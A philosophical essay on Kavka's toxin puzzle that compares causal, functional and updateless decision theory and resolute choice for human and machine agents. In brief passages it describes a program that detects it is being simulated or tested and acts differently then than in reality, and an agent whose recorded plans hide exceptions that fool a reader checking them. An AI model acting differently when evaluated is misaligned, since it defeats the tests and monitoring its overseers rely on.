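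Bratman has come to think that, even in ordinary situations, the long-run practical benefits of the norms of planning can't fully explain their force in a particular case. He argues this in *Rational Planning Agency* (2017), where he asks whether the norms would survive a planning agent's own reflection. According to Millgram's review of Bratman's *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, Bratman finds a further reason to keep to a plan in the importance of governing one's own life, and this reason is available at each moment.

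This reason doesn't apply to the toxin case. Bratman's example is Sartre's young man, who must choose between staying with his mother and fighting for the Free French, and who can't rank one above the other. If he decides to stay and later switches, he acts on something he values each time, but he governs his life over time less well than if he had stuck to his decision. But Bratman calls it stubbornness to stick to a plan when you sensibly believe you have conclusive reason to change it, and he thinks the toxin drinker has such a reason.

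The appeal to self-governance may also fit machines poorly. Millgram points out that many people let others run their lives, and that a battalion commander acting on orders is still irrational if his plans are incoherent. He doubts that we should explain the commander's failure differently from anyone else's. Similarly, a planning machine that only carries out its owner's aims may need stable plans as much as a person does, even if governing itself is not one of its aims.

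### Building the machine and drinking the toxin

A machine that will drink the toxin earns $990,000 from the billionaire and one that will refuse earns nothing, so the drinker is worth building if the extra work and missed opportunities cost less than $990,000. This calculation doesn't show that it is rational for the machine to drink in the afternoon, when the prize is already settled. Someone who accepts the from-now-on standard can agree with every figure and still think that the machine makes a mistake when it drinks.

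Even if it is rational to build an agent that will drink the toxin, we need a further principle to conclude that drinking it is rational, such as "an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that it was rational to install". Gauthier accepts a similar principle, and Parfit's example of the man with the coconut is a reason to doubt it. Bratman accepts a limited version, on which reasonable habits can make an act reasonable. He sets it aside in obvious cases for reflective agents, but not for the designer. He concludes that what counts as reasonable stability depends on which of these projects one is engaged in.

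A machine that sets its own threshold is both designer and agent. Shortly before midnight it reasons as a designer and raises v to $20,000, and the next afternoon it has to decide as an agent whether to leave v there. Bratman exempted the designer from Smart's objection because a designer doesn't also have to justify the act. This machine must justify it, and so must a person who spends the evening trying to make herself stubborn enough to drink.

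## A reader that runs the agent's program: the policy-selection answer

Functional decision theory (FDT) gives a machine a reason to drink that doesn't depend on its designer's wishes or its own earlier plans. The reason is clearest when the agent is a deterministic program, which always gives the same output for the same input, and the intention reader runs a copy of it. At midnight the reader tells the copy that it is noon, that the million is in the account and that the vial is on the table. The billionaire pays the agent at 10 a.m. if the copy chooses to drink, and pays nothing if it refuses. At noon, an agent that was paid receives the same input as the copy and makes its own choice.

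Yudkowsky and Soares don't discuss Kavka's puzzle, but their theory is easy to apply to this version of it. They compare an agent and an accurate model of the agent to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Neither calculator affects the other, but if both work, both show 7336. It would be a mistake to imagine the sum coming out differently on one while the other still shows 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the behaviour of two systems *subjunctively depends* on a function when both systems compute it. The calculators' colours have no such connection. If both happen to be pink, buying a green one in place of the first wouldn't have changed the colour of the second.

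The copy at midnight and the agent at noon compute the same function on the same input. At noon a follower of CDT imagines drinking and refusing with the bank balance held fixed, so it refuses and saves $10,000. A follower of FDT imagines its program giving a different output, along with changes to everything that depends on that output, including what the copy did at midnight. It drinks, because drinking and having the million is worth M − c, or $990,000, while refusing and having no million is worth $0.

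In a simplified form of Yudkowsky and Soares's notation, an agent that has observed x chooses the act a with the highest value of

- E[V | do(Act = a), Obs = x] according to CDT
- E[V | do(FDT(x) = a)] according to FDT

Here V is how well things go for the agent, and "do" means setting something directly and changing only what depends on it. CDT sets the physical act, and FDT sets the output of the decision procedure. An agent that follows CDT and sees the money takes it as given that the money is there, whereas one that follows FDT uses the observation only to identify which output it is choosing, namely the one its program gives on seeing the money.

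### Dai's version

Dai had proposed a similar theory in 2009, which came to be called updateless decision theory. An agent with source code S receives an input X and has to choose an output. Dai's idea is that whatever it chooses, every program that runs S on X will get that output. The agent therefore treats the world as a program, finds the places where it runs S on X, and picks the output that makes the whole program go best. The toxin offer makes a very short program:

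```
def world(S):
    money = 0
    news = "not paid"
    if S("paid") == "drink":     # midnight: the reader runs a copy
        money += 1000000
        news = "paid"
    if S(news) == "drink":       # noon: the agent acts
        money -= 10000
    return money
```

The program runs S twice. If S drinks on the input "paid", the result is $990,000, whatever S would have done without the money. If S refuses on "paid", the result is $0, or −$10,000 if S drinks when it hasn't been paid. So S should drink on "paid".

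Dai's agent is called "updateless" because it doesn't use what it observes to rule out possibilities. An ordinary reasoner who saw the million would rule out the possibility of not having it, and would then compare $1,000,000 with $990,000. Dai's agent ignores a possibility only when its choice makes no difference there, and its choice on "paid" determines whether the money arrives.

### The hitchhiker and the transparent boxes

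The toxin drinker gets the benefit first and suffers the harm later, and two better-known problems have the same structure. In Parfit's hitchhiker, an agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce this, but she can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Yudkowsky and Soares value the agent's life at $1,000,000. Once the agent is in the city, paying gains her nothing, so CDT advises against it. A follower of CDT who knows this about herself can't honestly say that she will pay, so the driver leaves her to die. A follower of FDT would pay once in the city, so she can honestly say that she will, and the driver rescues her.

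The other problem is Gary Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem, in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor has put $1,000,000 in one box only if she predicted that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would leave the $1,000 in the other. An agent who sees two full boxes can take $1,001,000 or $1,000,000. CDT recommends taking both boxes, while FDT recommends leaving the $1,000, because an agent whose procedure takes both boxes will find one of them empty.

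Yudkowsky and Soares regard these two problems as equivalent and wonder why many people would pay the driver but take both boxes. They suspect the framing is responsible, and mention that cheating the driver means betraying someone who saved your life. If people pay for that reason, the hitchhiker case lends little support to drinking the toxin, because nobody benefits when the drinker falls ill, just as nobody benefits from the $1,000 left in the box.

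Yudkowsky and Soares give three arguments for leaving the $1,000, which carry over to the toxin. The first is that an agent who would gladly have bound herself in advance should act as though she had. The second is that information shouldn't harm a rational agent, as it harms the evidential decision theorist. If she couldn't check her account before noon, she would drink, because drinking would be strong evidence of a favorable reading. If she can check, she will refuse once she sees the money, so the reader's copy of her refuses too and she gets nothing. She would therefore pay almost $990,000 to be unable to check. The third argument, on which they think the others rest, is that agents who follow FDT end up richer.

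### What the reader tells the copy

All of this assumes that the copy and the agent receive the same input. Suppose the reader tells the copy that it is noon but doesn't mention the money. Under policy selection, the agent can then follow the rule "drink if you have heard nothing about the money, and refuse if you have seen it". The copy drinks, so the billionaire pays the million. The agent sees the money, refuses to drink, and keeps the full $1,000,000. To prevent this, the billionaire would have to show the copy everything that the agent will see.

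*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, makes a similar point about Newcomb's problem. If an agent can detect whether it is inside the predictor's simulation, its best rule is to take one box when simulated and both when real. A program that could recognise the reader's test would likewise drink the toxin during the test and refuse it at noon.

An agent that can't tell whether it is the copy may have a reason to drink even under CDT. Suppose it assigns probability p to being the copy, and it wants the original to be rich. If it is the copy, choosing to drink causes a payment of $1,000,000. If it is the original, drinking costs $10,000. Drinking is better if p × $1,000,000 is more than (1 − p) × $10,000, so p only has to be above about 1%.

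This depends on what the copy cares about. In the comments on MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), one reader observes that a purely selfish simulation has nothing at stake, because it ends as soon as it chooses. It would reason that its choice matters only if it is the original, and would refuse. The commenter adds that updateless decision theory can't represent this kind of selfishness, since its agents value whole histories of the world without marking any individual as "me". That may be a defect in a theory for people, but the commenter sees no point in building an AI with such values.

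### A reader that looks only at midnight

Now suppose the reader inspects the agent's memory at midnight without running the agent's program. It pays if it finds a certain state there, such as the entry "drink the toxin" in a list of plans. A policy for this offer must specify whether the agent forms that state and whether it drinks.

| Policy | Reader runs the program | Reader checks for a state that can exist without drinking | Reader checks for a state that always leads to drinking |
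|---|---|---|---|
| Form the state, drink | $990,000 | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| Form the state, refuse | $0 | $1,000,000 | impossible |
| Don't form the state, drink | $990,000 | −$10,000 | −$10,000 |
| Don't form the state, refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Policy selection recommends forming the state in either case, but it recommends drinking only if the state always leads to drinking. If the state can exist without the drinking, a follower of policy selection refuses at noon, just as a follower of CDT does. When the reader runs the agent's program, the state makes no difference. An agent that gave the toxin no thought until noon would still win, provided its program makes it drink, so this reader pays for a disposition to drink, whether or not the agent has an intention.

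Kavka's contract allows a change of mind, so an agent can sincerely intend to drink, win the money, and then not drink. But if the scanner detects only real intentions, a recorded plan to drink doesn't count when the agent plans to ignore it. The agent therefore can't adopt "form the intention, then refuse" as a policy, and policy selection recommends drinking.

An artificial agent could make this distinction less clear. Suppose the entries in its list control what it does unless someone has already paid for the entry. It writes "drink the toxin" and cancels its afternoon appointments, but at noon the exception applies and it refuses to drink. A reader that looked only at the entry and the diary would pay. Checking for such exceptions too would bring the reader close to working out what the program will do at noon.

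The agent's own foresight can also make the reading depend on the later choice. Under Mele's rule, an agent can't intend to drink while convinced that it won't try, so it has to forecast its behaviour at noon before it can form the intention. The scanner itself predicts nothing, but its midnight reading still depends on how the agent reasons at noon. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Soares describe the hitchhiker's driver first as detecting lies and then as predicting payment. These abilities go together because the hitchhiker knows whether they will pay in the city.

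A reader might instead look for a feature that only correlates with drinking. MacAskill imagines a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. Similarly, suppose the billionaire pays every agent made by a certain company, because that company's agents usually drink. An agent's choice at noon doesn't affect who made it, so FDT recommends refusing. MacAskill thinks such cases undermine the theory, because the appeal of taking one box doesn't seem to depend on how the predictor makes her predictions. In the toxin case, though, refusing looks right, because an agent from that company gets the million whatever its program does at noon, and drinking wouldn't help an agent from any other company.

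MacAskill also objects that FDT has to switch its advice at some arbitrary point as a mere correlation gradually turns into a prediction. Part of the answer is that the advice can switch where the two options are worth the same, so that little is lost by choosing wrongly near that point. Suppose an agent has formed the state and thinks there is a probability p that the reader runs its program, and otherwise that the reader checks only for the state. Drinking is worth $990,000 either way, and refusing is worth (1 − p) × $1,000,000. The two are equal when p is c/M, or 1%, and drinking is better above that. A reply to MacAskill points out that every theory that maximises expected utility has switches like this. But this answer covers only an agent that is unsure how the reader works. If the agent knows that the reader runs a crude approximation of its program, FDT needs an account of partial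 dependence, which Yudkowsky and Soares don't supply.

### Paying for behaviour or for inner makeup

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no theory wins everywhere, since someone could always scan agents' brains and punish those who follow FDT. They claim only that FDT appears to do better than its rivals in *fair* problems, where the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in the problem at hand. They consider Newcomb's problem fair because the predictor doesn't care why an agent takes one box.

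By this standard the reader that runs the program is fair, even though it examines the agent more thoroughly than any brain scanner, because two programs with entirely different code win the same money if both drink. The reader that checks for a midnight state can pay one agent and not another when both would drink at noon, because only one of them has the entry. It therefore seems to pay for inner makeup, unless an agent can write the entry whenever it likes. In that case writing the entry is an action, and the reader is again paying for behaviour. Van Hees and Roy treat forming an intention as an action of this kind, but Kavka doubts that we can form intentions at will. So whether Kavka's own puzzle is fair depends on whether we can, which is much of what the puzzle is about.

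The billionaire also restricts how the intention can come about, since he forbids hypnosis and side bets. Mele's condition C goes further by excluding anyone who expects to have a reason to drink, as a follower of FDT does. She would lose the prize because of her theory, even if she was certain to drink. Gauthier's followers could object to the condition for the same reason.

In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), an edited version of his report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, Schwarz doubts that anyone can define fairness without already favouring FDT. (The journal rejected the paper, but *Cheating Death in Damascus*, by Levinstein and Soares (2020), later presented the theory in the *Journal of Philosophy* as a solution to the counterexamples facing both causal and evidential decision theory.) Schwarz argues that a follower of CDT can call Newcomb's problem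 unfair because the outcome depends partly on what is in the opaque box, which she can't control. She could say the same about the bank balance at noon. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no precise definition of fairness. In one of their own examples, someone punishes everyone who acts the same way as a copy of a particular FDT agent. That agent always loses, even though the punishment depends only on how people act.

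A reply under MacAskill's post suggests representing each problem as a game tree for a single player. It argues that unfair problems can't arise in this form, and that updateless decision theory just picks the best strategy for the whole tree. For the reader that runs the program, the copy's choice can be drawn as an extra move that the player can't tell apart from the real choice. Any strategy must then treat both moves alike, and the best strategy is to drink. For the reader that checks for a state, one adds a move for forming the state, and the best strategy is to form it and then refuse to drink. Each tree has a clear answer, but whoever draws it must first decide what counts as a move and which moves the player can't tell apart.

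### The branch and the policy

MacAskill thinks any plausible theory should respect a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: an agent who is certain of the situation and of each act's payoff should choose the act with the highest payoff. At noon the agent knows that it has the million and that drinking will only make it ill, so drinking violates the principle.

MacAskill's main example, Bomb, has higher stakes. You must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box is empty and costs $100 to take. The left-hand box contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death. A predictor who died long ago put the bomb there because her simulation of you took the right-hand box, and she left a note explaining this. If the simulation had taken the left-hand box, she would have left that box empty. She made a mistake only once in a trillion trillion predictions, and you will never meet another agent.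 MacAskill argues that under FDT you should take the left-hand box, because if your procedure chose it, there would almost certainly be no bomb in it and you would save $100.

The toxin drinker is better off than the agent in Bomb. When the reader is accurate, everyone who drinks under the best policy gets a million dollars, whereas the person who takes the bomb burns and gets nothing in return. A toxin case could be as harsh as Bomb only if the reader made mistakes.

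Abram Demski, whose comment on a draft MacAskill quotes, says that FDT is meant to maximise expected utility as judged by the prior, the probabilities that describe the problem before the agent has seen anything. A reply under the post compares the person facing the bomb to a gambler who lost a bet at a trillion trillion to one in their favour, since losing doesn't show that the bet was foolish. MacAskill answers Demski that if your prior favoured an avocado sandwich, but you have since tasted both avocado and hummus and prefer hummus, you should obviously choose hummus. Defenders of FDT can reply that a policy can respond to information, so "choose whichever you turn out to like" beats "choose avocado" even by the prior. Seeing the money should be treated differently from tasting the hummus only because the reader has already acted on how the agent responds to seeing the money.

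*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* compares Bomb to ransomware. An extortionist who predicts that a company will never pay has no reason to attack it, but very occasionally an extortionist predicts wrongly and attacks, and the company suffers for its policy. The post says, "Critics judge the branch; defenders judge the policy", and its author doesn't think the word "rational" settles who is right.

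Schwarz evaluates the choice from the situation the agent is already in. He calls it "insane" to accept ruin rather than pay a blackmailer $1 on the grounds that people who refuse are seldom blackmailed. Once the threat has come, not being blackmailed is no longer an option. By the same reasoning, going without the million is no longer an option at noon. Schwarz also disputes the claim that followers of FDT do better. Among agents who face the same choice, with the same money already in the account, the one who refuses is $10,000 ahead.

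A commenter on Schwarz's blog replies that, if predictions are perfect, nobody who follows CDT ever faces that choice. This reply works well when the reader runs an exact copy of a deterministic program. A program that would refuse after seeing the money never sees it, so it never gets the $1,000,000 that seems to be on offer at noon. Schwarz answers that he had fallible predictors in mind, and that he would rather test theories across a wide range of decision problems, however the agent came to face them. He says he can't prove that his test is better.

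FDT has its own difficulty with impossible agents. If a program in fact drinks on a given input, then "this program refuses on this input" is false in the way a wrong sum is. Schwarz points out that when mathematicians suppose such a falsehood, they accept whatever follows from it, including a contradiction. If FDT worked that way, supposing that the program refuses would imply both that the billionaire pays and that he doesn't. Yudkowsky and Soares say FDT's main drawback compared with CDT is that it lacks a good account of such suppositions. MacAskill adds that there may be no fact about whether two machines run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that puts a minus sign in front of every answer that ours shows without one. Whether it computes the same sums as ours depends on what the minus sign means in that country.

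An exact copy is the easiest case for FDT. *Pragmatic FDT* avoids impossible suppositions by having the agent look elsewhere for processes that match its own decision procedure, up to a relabelling of inputs and outputs, and that it could benefit from matching. The foreign calculator matches ours once we relabel the minus signs, and a faithful copy of a program "barely needs checking". If the agent finds no such match, it does what CDT recommends. This method gives a definite answer when the reader runs the agent's program, but much less guidance when the reader knows the agent as a shrewd friend would.

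Schwarz's Procreation case shows a problem that can arise when the dependence extends to other people's choices. You are deciding whether to have a child, which you know would make you miserable. You have reason to think your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, you might well not exist, and you would rather be miserable than not exist. Schwarz concludes that FDT tells you to have the child, which leaves you worse off than a follower of CDT in your place. A toxin reader that runs a copy of one agent doesn't involve anyone else's choices, so agents who drink the toxin don't have this problem.

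### Which agent to build

Schwarz and MacAskill both suspect that FDT answers a different question from CDT. Schwarz says that counting how often agents get into good situations amounts to asking which decision rule an engineer should build into an agent. MacAskill distinguishes a *criterion of rightness*, which specifies what makes an act right, from a *decision procedure*, a method for choosing. In chess, checkmate decides who has won, but players do better by following rules such as not bringing the queen out too early. He reads Yudkowsky and Soares as looking for the best procedure and then judging acts by whether they conform to it.

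MacAskill prefers to apply CDT separately to everything, including acts, rules and characters. In the toxin case, it would then be rational to be the kind of agent that drinks, if one can arrange it before midnight, but drinking would still be a mistake. He doesn't use Levy's label for this, "rational irrationality", because it is the disposition that is rational and the act that is irrational, so nothing is both. Schwarz adds that an engineer needn't build in FDT, because a follower of CDT with different desires can behave in the same way. For example, an agent proud enough to hate giving in to blackmailers will refuse to pay them. MacIntosh's drinker, who comes to want the toxin, is another agent of this kind.

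Defenders of FDT reply that a theory of choice should recommend itself. By CDT's own standards, an agent who expects to meet predictors should stop following CDT before they make their predictions, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't want to call a procedure rational if our best theory of rationality implies that we should abandon it. A commenter on MacAskill's post accepts his distinctions but insists that the best procedure should follow the best policy, and that the best policy should take the best acts. Critics can deny this, as Levy does.

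A program that has a copy inside the reader can give a better answer than Bratman's machine could after reading in its documentation why its designer had made it stubborn. When the copy went through this reasoning at midnight, the money wasn't settled, and the conclusion that it should drink caused the payment. The agent at noon goes through the same steps from the same input, so it would be odd for the reasoning to be sound in one run and unsound in the other. A follower of CDT will say that it matters where the reasoning takes place, since the run at noon can no longer cause a payment. That reply is consistent if the program knows which run it is, but the program then has to treat identical thoughts as good advice at midnight and bad advice at noon.

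*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, a 2026 forum post, accepts the critics' use of the word "rational" but still recommends the same conduct. It suggests making one general commitment now, always to do whatever it would have been good to have committed oneself to. Someone who has made this commitment pays the hitchhiker's driver while admitting that paying is irrational in the ordinary sense. The author thinks people can bind themselves like this, much as they decide at night to get up early, but regards it as an empirical question whether anyone could keep the commitment when facing a bomb. A person who could keep it would win the toxin money and could agree with nearly everything MacAskill says about drinking the toxin.

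### Two grounds for drinking

If the reader is accurate and the toxin is mild, policy selection and McClennen's resolute choice both lead the agent to drink. Policy selection can sound like resolute choice with a single, very early resolution, but only the resolute chooser needs an earlier plan. A policy selector drinks because the reading depends on the output she is choosing.

Suppose the reader runs an agent's program without telling it, and the agent first learns of the offer the next day, when it finds a million dollars in its account and a vial on the table. A resolute chooser has no earlier plan to carry out, but a policy selector drinks, because its copy would have faced the same surprise and the money would arrive only if the copy drank. Dai's theory goes further in counterfactual mugging, where a predictor tosses a coin and asks the agent for $100 if it lands heads. If it lands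 tails, the predictor pays $10,000, but only to agents who would have paid the $100 on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying on heads is worth $4,950 on average, so Dai's agent pays even if it first hears of the game after the coin has landed heads. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests that theories like McClennen's will fail in situations that nobody anticipated.

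Gauthier's test and policy selection can also disagree when the agent does have a plan. Suppose the agent planned to drink, the reader tested the copy on an ordinary vial, and at noon the agent learns that this batch is worse and would do it $50,000 worth of harm. Drinking would still leave it $950,000 better off than if it had never made the commitment, so by Gauthier's test it should drink. A policy selector would refuse, because the reader never tested what the program would do with a bad batch, and so the agent's payment doesn't depend on it.

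A policy selector therefore has a different reply to Smart's charge of rule-worship. She reckons that refusing to drink would do worse on this occasion, because refusing goes with an empty account, so she isn't obeying a rule that she can see will do worse. Smart would have to persuade her that the account would still be full if she refused. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that to accept this, she would have to imagine one calculator getting a different answer while the other stays the same.

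## A reader that makes mistakes: unpaid drinkers and failed threats

A policy selector can tell Smart that agents who refuse to drink don't get paid, but only if the reader is always right. If the reader makes mistakes, some agents who really intend to drink go unpaid. At noon, they already know that their account is empty, and it is much harder to say why they should drink.

### How accurate the reader has to be

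Suppose the reader says "yes" with probability a to an agent that will drink and with probability b to one that won't. An agent that drinks whether or not the money arrives gets M with probability a and always falls ill, so its policy is worth aM − c. A policy of refusing is worth bM. Drinking is the better policy when

aM − c > bM, which is the same as (a − b)M > c.

For a perfect reader, a is 1 and b is 0, so drinking is better whenever the prize is larger than the harm. With a prize of $1,000,000 and an illness valued at $10,000, the two policies break even when the gap between a and b is one percentage point, and drinking is better if the gap is any larger. A reader that says "yes" to 51% of drinkers and 49% of refusers is barely better than a coin toss, yet drinking is worth $500,000 and refusing $490,000. Because only the gap matters, if the reader says "yes" to 99.5% of drinkers and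 99% of refusers, almost everyone gets rich but refusing is better by $5,000.

These sums compare policies before the reading. A follower of CDT who is choosing at noon still refuses, whatever a and b are.

### Wapner's lie detector

Wapner (2024), in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, builds a model of this kind and then rejects its advice. In his version, a brain-scanning lie detector tests you on Tuesday, the money arrives on Wednesday if you pass, and the time for drinking is Thursday. You tell the machine what you intend, truthfully or not. Its *specificity* is the chance that it believes a true statement, and its *sensitivity* is the chance that it catches a lie. Wapner's example has a prize of $1,000,000, an illness as bad as losing $100,000, a specificity of 0.9 and a sensitivity of 0.8. On average, you can then expect:

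| | Tell the truth | Lie |
|---|---|---|
| **Intend to drink** | $800,000 | $700,000 |
| **Intend not to drink** | $100,000 | $200,000 |

The $700,000 is for someone who intends to drink but denies it. The machine detects this lie 80% of the time, and the billionaire then pays them for intending to drink. If the machine were better at detecting lies than at recognizing true statements, someone who intended to drink would have a better chance of being paid if they denied it.

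For someone who says "I will drink", a is 0.9 and b, the chance that the machine misses a lie, is 0.2. The gap of 0.7 is worth $700,000, which far outweighs the illness. In general, the gap is the specificity plus the sensitivity minus 1, whichever statement you make. Wapner estimates that current lie detectors have a specificity and a sensitivity between 0.70 and 0.80. Even if both are 0.70, the gap is 0.4, so intending to drink would be the better policy for any illness valued at less than $400,000. He points out that someone could therefore try the offer on real people, though he knows of nobody who has.

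But Wapner considers the model useless to a rational player, because it shows which intention would pay best, not which intentions she can form. He agrees with Kavka that she can't honestly intend to drink, so the best she can do is say she will and hope the machine doesn't detect the lie. Someone who believed drinking on Thursday could cause a deposit on Wednesday would do better.

Kavka's argument doesn't depend on how often the machine errs. Errors only reduce how much a player loses by being unable to form the intention. In Wapner's example, a rational player would miss out on $900,000 with a perfect detector. With the fallible one she misses out on $600,000, because she has a one-in-five chance of getting away with a lie.

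Wapner also borrows a comparison with golf from Hoefer and colleagues. The end of a golfer's swing comes after the ball has gone and can't affect its flight, but a golfer who knows an injury will stop her from completing the swing can't start it properly either. The comparison explains how a useless later act can matter to an earlier state. But it doesn't capture the drinker's difficulty, because a healthy golfer has no reason not to finish her swing.

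Wapner assumes, without discussing it, that people who intend to drink will do so on Thursday even if the machine wrongly took them for liars and they received no money on Wednesday. His calculations therefore count the full harm of the illness for everyone who intends to drink.

### An empty account at noon

Suppose the reader gives a "yes" for 90% of the agents that will drink and for none that won't, so a is 0.9 and b is 0. An agent sincerely intends at midnight to drink, but the reader gives a mistaken "no", and at noon she finds no money in her account.

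She could have planned for this by intending to drink only if the money arrived. That would spare her the illness whenever the reader made a mistake, but whether it would win her any money depends on what the reader accepts as an intention to drink.

| Plan at midnight | Reader accepts "drink if the money arrives" | Reader demands "drink whatever happens" |
|---|---|---|
| Drink whatever happens | $890,000 | $890,000 |
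| Drink only if the money arrives | $891,000 | $0 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 |

The $890,000 is 90% of a million minus the certain cost of the illness, and the $891,000 is 90% of $990,000.

Kavka's contract doesn't specify which reader the billionaire has. Most intentions have unspoken exceptions. For example, someone who intends to go to the dentist won't go if the building is on fire. Kavka's scanner never errs, so anyone who sincerely intends to drink gets paid and never has to decide whether going unpaid is an exception. A reader that runs the agent's program could easily require an intention without that exception. It would run a copy of the program twice, telling it once that the money had arrived and once that it hadn't, and would report an intention to drink only if the copy drank both times.

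If the reader accepts the conditional plan, the theories agree on it, because it is the most profitable plan and lets the unpaid agent pour the toxin away. They disagree when the reader is strict.

CDT tells an unpaid agent to refuse to drink, as it would if she had been paid. Gauthier doesn't discuss an unpaid drinker, but his version of the offer allows for one, because a shrewd donor judges your intention and pays according to what he believes. By Gauthier's test, she should also refuse, because her commitment has proved foolish: drinking would leave her $10,000 worse off than if she had ignored the offer.

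But she could have foreseen this at midnight, so on Gauthier's view she can't form the unconditional intention, and the strict reader never pays her.

He works through a similar case in which two farmers might help each other with the harvest. Without his neighbour's help, the first farmer ends up with 5. If she helps him and he returns the help, he has an 80% chance of 8 and a 20% chance of 0, for an average of 6.4, so assuring her that he will return the help seems worthwhile. But if he is unlucky, honouring the assurance would leave him with 0, when he would have had 5 if he had never given it, so under Gauthier's test he need not honour it. He can sincerely assure her only that he will help if his luck is good. Relying on that would be worth 8 on average to her, less than the 9 she can get by harvesting alone. She would accept an unconditional assurance, which would be worth 10 to her,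 but he can't sincerely give one.

MacIntosh describes a partner who will make it 80% likely that he cooperates first if you make it certain that you will cooperate second. You may then have to cooperate with someone who has already failed to cooperate with you. MacIntosh observes that your commitment looks like an assurance but has the structure of a threat, because carrying it out can leave you worse off than if you had never made it. The toxin offer has the same structure when a strict reader makes mistakes, because you may have to drink the toxin without being paid.

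Gauthier's agent would do better not to look at her account. If she couldn't learn her balance before noon, she would expect to be $890,000 better off for having made and honoured the commitment, so by his test she should drink. She could then form the intention and would have a 90% chance of getting the million. If she knows she will see the balance, she gets nothing. She would therefore pay almost $890,000 to keep the bank from telling her. Yudkowsky and Soares object to evidential decision theory because it allows this kind of harm from information.

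### What policy selection asks of the unpaid drinker

If the reader is strict, policy selection requires the agent to drink even when her account is empty. Before the reading, the rule "drink whatever happens" was worth $890,000, and every other rule was worth nothing or less. An updateless agent doesn't change this ranking when she finds the account empty.

She does have to choose the whole rule at once. Suppose she assumes she would refuse with an empty account. The strict reader then never pays her, so what she would do with a full account makes no difference. If she also assumes she would refuse with a full account, drinking with an empty one would only make her ill. Neither half of her rule is worth changing alone, although changing both would gain her $890,000. Yudkowsky and Soares mention that in their preferred version of FDT the agent compares whole policies, which avoids this problem.

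The case for drinking is weaker here than it was with a perfect reader. That reader never paid an agent that would refuse, but this one leaves one in ten sincere drinkers unpaid, and drinking won't change that. The policy selector can only say that her rule was best on average, and Smart can reply that she now knows how this occasion has turned out.

The reply is more troubling when the reader is less accurate. If a is 0.02 and b is 0, "drink whatever happens" is still worth $10,000 on average, because the condition requires only a 1% chance of payment. Of 100 agents who follow the rule, about two receive $1,000,000 and the other 98 make themselves ill for nothing. A defender can point out that the group is $1,000,000 richer in total than a group of refusers, but the 98 get none of that money.

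It is less clear what resolute choice recommends. If it means carrying out whichever plan was best at the outset, the unpaid agent drinks. But McClennen seems to require less. According to *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, he defends keeping a resolution when the earlier and later selves both see a disadvantage in breaking it, or when both prefer keeping it to the harm of a conflict between them. By the afternoon, the unpaid agent has gained nothing from the plan and would save $10,000 by dropping it, so this defence appears not to apply. The chapter argues that a resolution should hold even in such cases, as something like a law of reason in Kant's sense. It adds that McClennen resists separating resolute choice from practical benefits.

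According to the same chapter, McClennen accepts that an agent who made no resolution may consider what she would have resolved had she thought about it earlier. That would bring him close to policy selection in cases where an agent first learns of the offer from the money in her account. The lack of an earlier plan may therefore separate the two theories less than it seemed. They differ more clearly over the empty account. McClennen's later self needs a benefit she can still recognise at noon, while a policy selector needs only a rule that was best on average before the reading.

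### When a threat fails

Nuclear deterrence relies on a conditional intention to retaliate if the enemy attacks. Kavka described the problem in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* and returned to it in his book *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987), where he suggests that such an intention may seem evil yet prevent a terrible act without harming anyone. The nation has to act on its intention only if the threat has failed and can no longer prevent the attack. In this respect a nation under attack resembles the unpaid drinker, even if the enemy read its intention correctly and attacked anyway.

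In *Just Imagine*, Kroon (2004) describes a woman who could probably stop her partner from cheating again by sincerely intending to leave him if he did. But even if he cheated again, leaving would make things worse for her. Forming the intention is the rational option, so if she is fully rational, she should do it. Yet she also sees that leaving would go against the balance of her reasons, so it seems she can't form the intention. Kavka accepts both points and concludes that a fully rational agent sometimes can't take the rational option.

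Kroon disagrees about both this threat and the toxin. He compares these intentions to a resolution to make a bungy jump, and argues that imagining the situation beforehand can make rational an act that would otherwise be irrational. His proposal may explain how the woman could form her intention, but it is harder to see why her preparation should still give her a reason to leave once her partner has cheated again.

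The paradox arises only if carrying out the threat serves no purpose. David Lewis points out in *Devil's Bargains* (1984) that retaliation might serve a purpose, for instance if a nation has staked its reputation on it. A toxin drinker who expected other billionaires to hear whether she drank at noon might likewise have an ordinary reason to drink.

Gauthier's example of a threat without such a purpose concerns two farmers who maintain a lane together. One plans to stop helping because she knows that the other needs the lane and will maintain it alone. He threatens to let it go to ruin. Suppose maintaining it alone would cost him an extra $1,000, losing it would cost him $3,000, and a sincere threat has a 90% chance of keeping her at work. Making no threat costs him $1,000, while making one and carrying it out if it fails costs him $300 on average. If the threat does fail, though, he has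 to choose between letting the lane go to ruin, which costs him $3,000, and maintaining it alone, which costs him $1,000.

In 1984 Gauthier would have told the farmer to let the lane deteriorate, because forming the intention to do so had been his best option. By the same rule, the unpaid agent should drink. In 1994 Gauthier said the farmer should maintain the lane, because carrying out the threat would leave him worse off than if he had never made it. Since a rational farmer can foresee this, he can't sincerely make the threat, and he ends up maintaining the lane alone.

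Gauthier changed his mind because the farmer learns something when his threat fails. The farmer made the threat believing it was his best course of action, and now he knows it wasn't. When an assurance brings the help he wanted, he has no such reason to reconsider and can honour it. An empty account is the same sort of bad news as a failed threat. A policy selector can answer that the farmer always knew the threat had a 10% chance of failing, so its failure doesn't show that his plan was bad, only that he was unlucky. Gauthier admits that the farmer may have expected the threat to fail and still reasonably thought it worth making. But he thinks the farmer should take the failure into account when deciding whether to carry out the threat.

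### Offers that come every year

Gauthier thinks it can be rational to carry out a failed threat if doing so is part of a policy. For example, a firm may have a policy of retaliating whenever a competitor cuts prices. Retaliating on a particular occasion may lose the firm money, but Gauthier thinks it should still retaliate if it is, or can expect to be, better off than if it had never had the policy.

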